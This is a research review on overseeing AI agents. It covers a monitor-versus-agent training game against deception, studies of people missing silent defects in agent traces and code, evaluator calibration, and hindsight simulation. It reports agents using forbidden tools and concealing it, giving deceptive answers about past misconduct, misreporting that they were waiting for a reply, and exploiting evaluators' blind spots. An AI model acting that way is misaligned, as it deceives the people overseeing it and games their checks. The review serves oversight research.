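An agent's trace often contains information that its evaluator doesn't look at. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use a second language model to read the trace and penalise the agent for what it finds. They treat training as a game between the agent and this monitor.

After each run, the agent receives its usual reward, R_obs, based on what the evaluator sees. The monitor reads the full trace and either reports no problem or makes an accusation. An accusation has to quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence against it, and explain how the two conflict. A third model, the verifier, first checks that the quotations really appear in the trace and then judges whether they support the accusation. Its score v runs from −1 for a fabricated accusation to 1 for a clearly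 supported one. The monitor's reward is v, and the agent's is

R_obs − λ · max(0, v),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The verifier stays fixed, while the monitor and the agent both learn. The monitor learns faster, so that it can keep up with new ways of avoiding detection.

Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest in every equilibrium of the game if the verifier never makes a mistake, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and the penalty for deception always outweighs what the agent gains from it. An equilibrium here means that the monitor makes the best possible report on every run and the agent can't do better by changing its policy. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the penalty meets a stricter condition.

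The experiments covered three settings. In a role-play, the agent had a private work log describing its own past misconduct, and a user asked what had gone wrong. In a search task, the agent had access to a lookup tool that revealed the correct answer, but its instructions forbade using it. In an online shopping task, two forbidden tools made it easier to find the right product. The table shows the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B. The frozen monitor used the same accusations and verifier but didn't learn.

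| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive answers | 69.0% | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Search: runs with the forbidden tool | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Search: correct without the tool | 33.2% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.4% |
| Shopping: successful without the tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

In the search task, rewarding only correct answers took the agent from almost never using a tool to using it every time. Training with the learning monitor removed this habit from agents that already had it. The two smaller agents also stopped using the tool, and their rates of deceptive answers in the role-play fell to 6.3% and 9.4%. A smaller, older model worked about as well as the monitor for Qwen3-8B. The monitor's own learning made a large difference in Qwen3-8B's role-play but added only about five percentage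 points to its success in shopping.

Li and colleagues write that training on the task reward alone pushed deception to nearly 100% in all tasks. But in their role-play results, deception fell from 69.0% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 80.9% to 76.7% for a smaller Qwen model.

They also count every use of a forbidden tool as deception. In the search task, each answer had to name its sources. After training on the task reward, Qwen3-8B broke the rule openly in most runs and used the tool without disclosing it in only 5.2%. Open use can still count as deceptive inflation in the sense used by Lang and colleagues, because the automatic scorer checked only the answer and gave full marks for work that broke the rules. But it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to hide anything.

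The role-play tests a different limitation, because its reward model received the whole record, including the private work log. The model could still fail to recognise a misleading answer, as could the people who had the passage but only three minutes. It gave the honest Qwen3-8B agent a lower score (2.41) than the agent trained only on the reward model's scores (3.16).

The theoretical guarantee is hard to apply to these experiments because it requires a limit on the verifier's error for every possible report, whereas Li and colleagues measured average error rates. One of the three verifiers they tried had an estimated error of 0.485, just below the theorem's limit of 0.5, and rejected about 24% of valid reports. They also claim that any λ above 1 cancels the gains from deception when task rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is true only if the monitor catches the deception and the verifier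 gives it the full score. With λ at 1.2, an agent that gains 1 point by cheating and receives a verifier score of 0.5 keeps 0.4 points, more than it would get for failing honestly.

During training, automatic rules scored the search and shopping tasks, and a reward model scored the role-play; no people served as evaluators. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, counted the deceptive role-play answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

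The monitor also can't report a consequence that never appears in the trace, and its instructions are to ignore ordinary mistakes and poor work. If the kitchen robot openly records that it set the oven to 250°C and then leaves, the monitor has no dishonesty to report, and the evaluator still doesn't find out that the lasagne burnt.

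## Can people find faults in long runs by language-model agents?

Li and colleagues had a second language model read the trace. In everyday use, a person often has to read it, usually after the agent has finished. A software agent can leave the reviewer a plan, a trace of its actions and its stated reasons for them, screenshots, test results and a final answer.

Plans, traces, screenshots, test results and final answers each give an incomplete account of the work. The agent writes the plan before it starts, so the plan can be sensible even if the work goes wrong. The agent also writes much of the trace, which can contain false statements about what happened. A screenshot shows only the part of the page that was visible at that moment. A passed test shows that a program handled one case correctly, but it may fail on untested cases. The final answer is the quickest to read, but it may not show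 how the agent arrived at it.

Agents can now take on tasks long enough to leave reviewers with very long records. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but warned that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. The figure refers to a person's working time, not the agent's, and a model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. It therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the agent alone for 16 hours. It also doesn't measure the length of the trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into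 one of 80.

### How often people check agents at work

Companies have tended to let agents take far fewer steps without human intervention. Wang and colleagues cite *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 68% of deployed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents.

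The survey covers 86 systems in use or on trial, but every question was optional. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Those 31 could tick several methods, and 52% ticked evaluation by a language model, so the 74% is the share that used human checks, not the share that relied on them most. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks, and even with a random sample of 31, the true share could be between about 57% and 86%. The answers date from July to October 2025, before the current generation of models.

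Teams told the interviewers that they deliberately limited the number of steps an agent takes, partly because agents plan unpredictably. But people can't check everything when an agent stops. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval, and the team learns of the agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some took an unusually long run as a sign that the agent had gone wrong, but the developers did most of their checking afterwards. They found this tiring because they hadn't written the code, and because any correction by the agent could change other parts of it, so they had to review everything again. To save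 time, they often assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

### Wrong results from a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. People can edit the plan or take over the browser.

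In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong final results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll to the appetiser section |
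| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family's aquarium visits | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed a child's price that it couldn't find |

The person with the incomplete order had read the log and believed it. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

These figures count wrong results, which can include mistakes that people noticed and accepted. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. The researchers also scored generously, accepting several recipe lists as reasonable although only one of the ten was fully correct.

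Some faults were hard to see because the agent had filled a gap in the instructions with an assumption. For example, it assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which mattered because residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A trace can list every action without showing where the agent made a choice for the user.

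### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

The researchers next tried three shorter ways to present a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements for the answer and the assumptions behind it. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. With 23 judgements per format, the gap between the flowchart and the checklist is six judgements. Each format also had its own tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

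Half of the participants explained at least one mistaken verdict of "correct" by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium task, for example, might show the agent finding the ticket page, looking up the prices, multiplying them by four visits and comparing the totals. A careful person would do the same, so a reviewer recognises her own approach and approves. But the agent guessed a price in the second step, and the flowchart would look the same if it had found the real one.

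Screenshots could mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they saw evidence for every requirement they could think of. That evidence came from pages the agent had chosen to visit, so the screenshots could not show a better source that the agent never opened. One participant remarked that such citations make the reviewer follow the agent's path.

People also used the process to find real mistakes, so hiding it wouldn't solve this. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer of a hiking trail had children, which the task required. People who had the checklist often felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than people with the other two formats.

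For the last study, the researchers therefore linked the checklist to the trace. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and a click led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight runs, four with this interface and four with the original, and had about five minutes per run. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
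|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The result looks worse in the second row's counts, which follow from the averages they report for each type of response. People caught no more wrong answers overall with the new interface, and the two extra correct judgements came from fewer rejections of correct answers.

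The gain in speed could be chance, since there were so few people and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent. However, a plausible reason for the rise is that the checklist gave green ticks to requirements the agent had wrongly claimed to meet. The researchers had filled it in by hand, following the trace even where it was false, and they suspect that these ticks made people more confident. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

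### Coming back to a finished run

Magentic-UI was slow, and eight of the 12 people in the first study said they would like to leave it running, do something else and return to review the result. The researchers had asked everyone to run three tasks at once, so slowness may not have caused the multitasking. Returning was difficult because of what Magentic-UI displayed. Nine participants found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to connect to what had happened. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment.

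Some people leave agents unattended in everyday use. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One said they gave an agent a task, did something else and came back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The study didn't compare people who left with people who stayed, so it doesn't show how many more mistakes people miss when they leave.

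A reviewer who comes back late may also see only the end of a long chain of mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who opened the last page of this trace would see what looked like an agent waiting for a slow colleague. She would have to go back to the renamed account and the misdirected message to find out that no reply could come.

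To see how typical this is, the same researchers examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In the larger of their two collections, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that the evidence reviewers need is often in the trace, but no people supervised these runs, so the study doesn't show whether they would find it. A language model also annotated the runs, and no person checked its records. In 59% of the runs that had an earlier human label, the model placed the start of the fault within one step of that label, although the two labels mark slightly different things.

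### Visible and silent defects in code

Programs are easier to check than most web searches because a reviewer can run them. Dissanayake and colleagues used this in their main experiment, in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills had a coding agent write six short functions each. (This is the 36-participant study that Wang and colleagues cite in their overview of human oversight, so their summary is not separate evidence.)

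Two of the functions were correct. Two had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

People readily noticed the visible defects, which they could hardly have missed because they had to get the checks to pass before going on. They found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

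Few of these failures came from people doing nothing. The table shows how far they got with the 71 silent defects.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

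People fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work.

One function, for example, had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. An example without a refund gives the right total every time. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and the program returns 50. The reviewer has to consider how the program might be wrong to think of this test. Even when people had produced the decisive evidence, they didn't realise what it meant in five of 35 cases.

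People were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so their confidence was nearly useless as a warning. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, mainly when compared with their own ratings on other tasks. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

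People also spent longer on the defects they fixed than on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time went into the repair. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed, compared with 43% on those they missed. They may have been reading and thinking during these pauses, so software that measures reviewers' care by their activity could give the more careful ones lower ratings.

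The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they reviewed a correct function in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. People also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the session than in the first (18 of 35, against 10 of 36), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This raises the question of whether warm-up tasks help evaluators.

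### From review decisions to training feedback

These studies show that people with relevant experience can check an agent's work, feel confident and still accept serious mistakes. They can't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose the defects or the wrong answers and most of the tasks took minutes. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being studied, or less careful because nothing depended on the result. One programmer in the silent-defect study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would have got more checking.

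The same error rates may not apply to ratings used for training, since none of these studies trained an agent on people's judgements. Human checks in companies often have a different purpose. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used language models without any further training, and their reviewers check an output to decide whether to use it.

That decision depends on what the person needs. The participant who accepted five of six recipes had a list good enough for the purpose, and developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they checked prototypes much less strictly than code for an existing product. An algorithm that recorded each acceptance as "good" would learn that incomplete lists and careless code are fine in general. A paid evaluator with written criteria might reject both, but she might also know less about the task than its user and have less time.

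If developers trained an agent on review decisions, they would reward it for answers whose faults the reviewers missed. In the last Microsoft study, people with the new interface accepted 35 answers, of which 11 were wrong. Nearly a third of the "good" ratings would have gone to wrong answers, although the share would be smaller for an agent that is wrong less than half the time. The agents in these studies also didn't change, whereas training would push an agent towards faults its evaluators can't see.

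People can blame a wrong final answer on an agent that had nothing to do with it. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 runs in one part of a public collection of failures, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human labellers had blamed a different agent, most often the one that browsed the web. If a developer used those labels as feedback, training would penalise the blamed agents for the coordinator's crash.

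## Does practice make people better evaluators?

In the silent-defect study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more defects in the second half of the session than in the first. Either practice or seeing how their earlier solutions turned out could explain the improvement. The difference matters when planning a practice phase, because people can practise several different things.

| What people practise | Error it could reduce | What the practice has to include |
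|---|---|---|
| The controls and their own timing | Correct ratings that reach the wrong action | An agent that moves at its usual pace |
| How the task behaves | Praise for visible progress in the wrong direction | A chance to try the task or watch complete runs |
| What later follows from an action | Ratings that rest on a bad prediction | The delayed result of each practice run |
| The standard to apply | Different scores for the same behaviour | Examples with agreed scores |

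Practice at one part of evaluating won't necessarily help with another. If every practice clip ends when the kitchen robot walks out, the evaluator will get quicker with the remote but still won't know that 250°C burns a lasagne. Showing her how each practice dinner turned out could teach her that, and she could then press "bad" as soon as the robot turns the dial to 250°C. If the camera doesn't show the dial, she can only learn how often such clips end in a burnt dinner, and that average would go out of date as training changed the robot.

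Practice can show evaluators what the agent tends to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing evaluators the agent's real behaviour before they give preferences, and suggests repeating this as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, because a developer who showed only successful runs would be manipulating the ratings.

Examples can also shift people's standards. MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at its task, and showed them examples of each before they trained it. Participants tended to give positive feedback if the dog had been bad before and negative feedback otherwise. Evaluators who practise on a robot that performs very badly might therefore rate a mediocre one too generously.

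### Practice runs and comprehension checks

Many experiments include practice, usually to keep beginners' mistakes out of the results. In the TAMER experiments, Knox and Stone treated each person's first two Tetris runs and first Mountain Car run as practice and reported results from the later runs. The paper doesn't compare the practice runs with the later ones, so readers can't tell whether anyone improved. A comparison would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because people can also get tired or bored between runs.

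In Peng and colleagues' study of the dog that changed speed, participants completed a tutorial on rewarding and punishing the dog, then had to train it in the tutorial's environment. The researchers excluded the 11.3% who failed. Passing shows that someone can work the interface, but it is weak evidence of how well they will judge a dog in an unfamiliar environment. Participants who passed trained two dogs, one after the other, in the same three environments, but the paper doesn't report whether they did better with the second.

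Excluding people can raise average accuracy without improving anyone's ratings. Suppose nine evaluators get 80% of their ratings right and a tenth gets 30% right, for an average of 75%. If the tenth fails a comprehension check and is excluded, the average rises to 80%. Discarding early runs also changes which data count, without showing whether evaluators improved between the first run and the last. Both are reasonable ways to get cleaner data, but neither measures the effect of practice.

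### Calibration rounds for annotators

Projects that pay people to rate the outputs of AI models sometimes start with calibration rounds, in which annotators score practice examples and then discuss their disagreements. In *RoboJudge* (2026), a project on judging AI-generated videos of robots, annotators completed four rounds, each based on 100 practice videos, and received feedback from reviewers who checked their scores against the written criteria. Exact agreement on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 32.8% in the first round to 52.9% in the last, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%.

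This is a clear improvement, though almost half the scores still didn't match exactly. The improvement could have come from the reviewers' feedback, from growing familiarity with the scale, or from later videos being easier to score. The figures don't include a group that scored the same videos without the feedback.

Evaluators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If they all learned to give 5 out of 5 to any clip in which a robot puts a dish neatly in the oven, they would agree perfectly but overrate every clip where the food later burned. Calibration can teach evaluators a shared standard, but it can teach them to foresee delayed results only if the agreed scores account for those results.

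Some calibration rounds are much smaller. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, two raters scored the same ten responses and discussed any scores that differed by two points or more. Nobody graded this round, because it was meant to settle how to interpret the criteria.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, both trained and screened its annotators. They read a guide to 11 categories of risk, studied three worked examples for each, labelled 15 or 30 practice cases and discussed their disagreements. Only those who matched at least 80% of the reference labels could continue. The annotators who remained may have learned the criteria well or agreed with the reference labels from the start.

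This kind of selection raises the question of whose standard people are learning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. One criterion was how often candidates agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a rough minimum. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Using the researchers' judgment as the standard is fine when the question is whether a program runs, but an annotator who learns to agree with them about how brown a lasagne should be has only learned their taste.

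### Training people to follow a preference model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports the most direct experiments on training evaluators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. They did this for the two models described earlier, partial return (the reward collected within a clip) and regret (how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones).

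Participants first learned a game in which a van drives across a grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. It also loses a point or two with each move and gains one point for each coin. People then compared pairs of short clips, usually three moves long. If the van leaves its route for a coin in one clip and heads straight for its destination in the other, partial return can favour the first clip while regret favours the second.

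The researchers tried three ways of influencing these choices:

- **Showing the numbers:** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This requires software that already knows the true rewards, so it only served to test whether people could be influenced at all.
- **Training:** People learned to calculate the relevant quantity and then compared 18 practice pairs. They got feedback on the last 12 and were also told how not to choose.
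- **Changing the question:** Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

The researchers also tested whether training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. In another version of the van game, tunnels moved the van to random places, so regret differed from a third model, change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck.

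| Intervention | Target model | People, intervention / control | Choices that fit the model, control → intervention | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
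| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Changing the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
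| Changing the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

Training significantly increased the fit with both regret and partial return in the original game, but only with partial return in the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it to a second game. These people found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, but their average difficulty was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Another explanation is that there was less room for improvement, since the control group's choices already fitted regret 73% of the time.

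Training probably had a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the trained groups also answered a different question. The researchers asked them which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group said which path they preferred. In a separate experiment, changing the question alone improved the fit with partial return by about 10 percentage points, nearly half of the 22 points gained from training and a new question together. The wording differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough. The significance tests also compared hundreds of individual choices made by only ten people per group.

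A better fit didn't always produce a better reward function either. After people had trained on partial return, the algorithm learned a good reward function from their answers less often than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of pairs in which one clip ended early. Without such pairs, the algorithm can't tell whether an average step is good or bad. Performance improved when they added 50 of these pairs with computer-generated answers. The paper concludes that all the training led to better reward functions, but its table of results contradicts this.

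Practice results also predicted later performance poorly. Among the ten people trained on regret, those who followed the rule more closely in their last six practice comparisons didn't follow it more closely in the 50 that counted (correlation −0.14). Ten people are too few to be sure, but a short practice test may be a poor way to choose evaluators.

### Clearer preferences or different ones?

This kind of training may change the preferences people report instead of helping them express the ones they already have. After the main training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, even though people taught partial return followed it in about three quarters of their choices.

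Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people turn their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. An algorithm that assumes partial return will draw the wrong conclusions about someone who chooses by regret. Teaching her to choose by partial return could help the algorithm infer what she wants, but she has to leave out part of what she knows. The researchers told people learning partial return not to choose a path because it might lead to a higher score later. An evaluator following this instruction in the kitchen would ignore the burnt dinner she could see coming. That causes no harm if the algorithm learns about burnt dinners from other clips and can work out which actions lead to them. If no clip shows a burnt dinner, the training has removed the only warning the algorithm would have received.

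The researchers also respond to the concern that training merely taught people more about the game's rewards. They had removed participants who didn't understand the game. They argue that if one group had simply understood the rewards better, its choices should have fitted both models better than the other groups' choices did, but no group's choices fitted both models best.

This is convincing for partial return, since the preferences of people trained on it fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did. It is less convincing for regret because, by the paper's own ranking, the preferences of people trained on regret fitted both models better than the control group's did. The researchers also removed only 1 of the 11 people in the regret group for poor understanding or inattention, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The groups are small, but working out the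 best possible final score may well have taught people how the game works. If so, the practice helped, but not only because people learned to follow a particular preference model.

These results don't show how training affects preferences people already have, because the researchers set the rewards, such as how many points to deduct for a sheep. The researchers could therefore check whether the algorithm recovered those rewards, but people's own preferences can't be checked against a known answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them. Practice could help someone with a stable preference express it more consistently. It may also create a preference in someone who had none, and that person's answers would look just as consistent.

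### Practice in teaching robots

There is better evidence that people's teaching improves across several tasks, but it comes from demonstrations, in which a person shows a robot what to do. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people taught a robot arm by moving it with their hands. The tasks were packing boxes, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. People had to divide each task into parts the robot could reuse, such as picking up a fork, instead of recording every table setting from start to finish.

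After each task, participants watched a video of an expert's solution, then started a different task. They divided their second task into reusable parts significantly better than their first, and maintained the improvement in the third and fourth. They also taught faster. Different groups did the tasks in different orders, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the last task being the easiest.

Everyone both practised and watched the videos, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The videos may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people learned to divide a task properly only after watching an expert do so in the same setting. The paper's own participants never saw what the robot had learned from them, so they can't have improved by observing the results of their teaching. Such feedback might have helped them further. *Quantifying Teaching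 Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) reports that people guided by a visualisation came close to the maximum possible teaching performance, while unguided teachers struggled.

Evaluators need somewhat different skills from demonstrators. Demonstrators have to provide a useful set of examples, while evaluators have to recognise good and bad behaviour in whatever the robot does. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) is closer to evaluation, because its participants specify how much reward the robot should get in randomly chosen situations. The plan is for 20 people, randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups are tested on two skills, practise teaching one of them over five phases, and then repeat the tests. Only one group receives guidance during practice. This is a good way to measure the value of guidance and whether it carries over to the skill people didn't practise,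 but it doesn't compare practice with no practice.

A brief search, which included annotation projects from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that isolates the effect of practice on people's ratings of agents. The preference training experiment comes closest because it assigned people at random and had an untrained control group. But it also changed the question, and it measured how well people followed a rule, not whether they had become better at foreseeing delayed results.

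### How to test practice with delayed results

An experiment could use videos of a kitchen robot and randomly assign people to three groups. One group would rate 30 practice runs that end when the robot leaves the kitchen. Another would rate the same runs but see the finished dinner after each rating. A control group would spend the same time on an unrelated task, so that everyone was equally tired. All three groups would then rate 40 new runs without seeing the results, which the researchers would already know.

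If the people who practised without seeing results did better than the control group, practice with the controls and the task would be enough to help. Any further advantage for the people who saw the dinners would come from learning what the robot's actions lead to. To measure timing separately, the researchers could add clips with an obvious mistake at a known moment, such as a dropped dish, and record how long people take to respond.

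The new runs would need to include different dishes. Someone who has watched ten lasagnes burn may have learned only that 250°C is bad, and would wrongly reject a pizza. About half of the dinners should turn out well, because seeing many failures can make people suspicious of everything. With that split, an evaluator who pressed "bad" every time would catch all the burnt dinners but be right about only about half of the runs.

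The experiment would also need more than ten people per group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, ten people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points between two groups. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 23 people per group, and 5 points about 90. The researchers should include everyone they assigned in the analysis, even people who do badly in practice, because removing them could make practice look helpful when it wasn't.

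Finally, the researchers could train a separate robot on each group's ratings and have that group rate what its robot does. If seeing the dinners taught people only to spot the original robot's mistakes, their advantage should shrink as training changes the robot's behaviour.

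## Does asking again after the result is known improve feedback?

Practice can help evaluators predict results, but an evaluator who waits until 18:45 to rate the lasagne doesn't have to predict anything. Waiting is often impractical. It can take years to find out whether advice about a course or a career was good, and testing bad advice on real people could harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators a simulated result before asking for a rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

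### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy. Let s be the true state of the world, including each television's features, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is her expected utility, or how well things will turn out for her on average, given s and z. It depends on z because her beliefs determine what she buys.

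The customer doesn't know s, so she has to rely on her own belief b(s | z) about it. The foresight value is how well she expects things to go:

V_foresight = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z).

The hindsight value replaces her belief with the simulator's. With w for the information the simulator has,

V_hindsight = Σ P(s | w) · EU(s, z).

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot tells the customer that a cheap model has the feature she needs, and she decides to buy it because she is 95% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the television has only a 40% chance of having the feature, based on the simulator's information, the hindsight value is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. A more enthusiastic sales pitch could make her 99% sure and raise the foresight value to 0.98 without changing the hindsight value. The chatbot can raise the hindsight value only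 by getting her to make a better decision.

This works only if w doesn't include the chatbot's advice, because a simulator given a false claim might simulate the outcome as if the claim were true. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. But the evaluator still knows what the chatbot said, so a charming chatbot could get a better rating than a blunt one for the same purchase.

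The simulation also has to run long enough to reach the consequence. If it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in total reward between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 points for N = 0, which corresponds to an ordinary rating without hindsight, and 0.13 points for N = 40. At γ = 0.99, it is still 66 points after 40 steps. The formula covers only the error from stopping early and assumes nothing about whether the simulated steps are right.

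### From advice to training

Each round of data collection in the simulated shop has four steps, and training follows:

1. **Advice:** A simulated customer describes what she needs to the chatbots of two shops, and each gives her advice. The chatbots are small language models, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.
2. **Decision:** The customer, played by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
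3. **Simulated result:** The larger model also acts as the simulator and reports whether the product meets her requirement.
4. **Rating:** The customer says which shop served her better.
5. **Training:** An algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards the kind of advice that customers preferred, using 10,000 such comparisons.

The conventional method, used as the comparison, leaves out the third step. Hindsight comes in two versions. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of the information, such as whether the product she bought is suitable. With full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle" hindsight, she learns all of it.

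Liang and colleagues score each decision by its true utility, separately from the customer's rating. True utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an unsuitable product. If she buys a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

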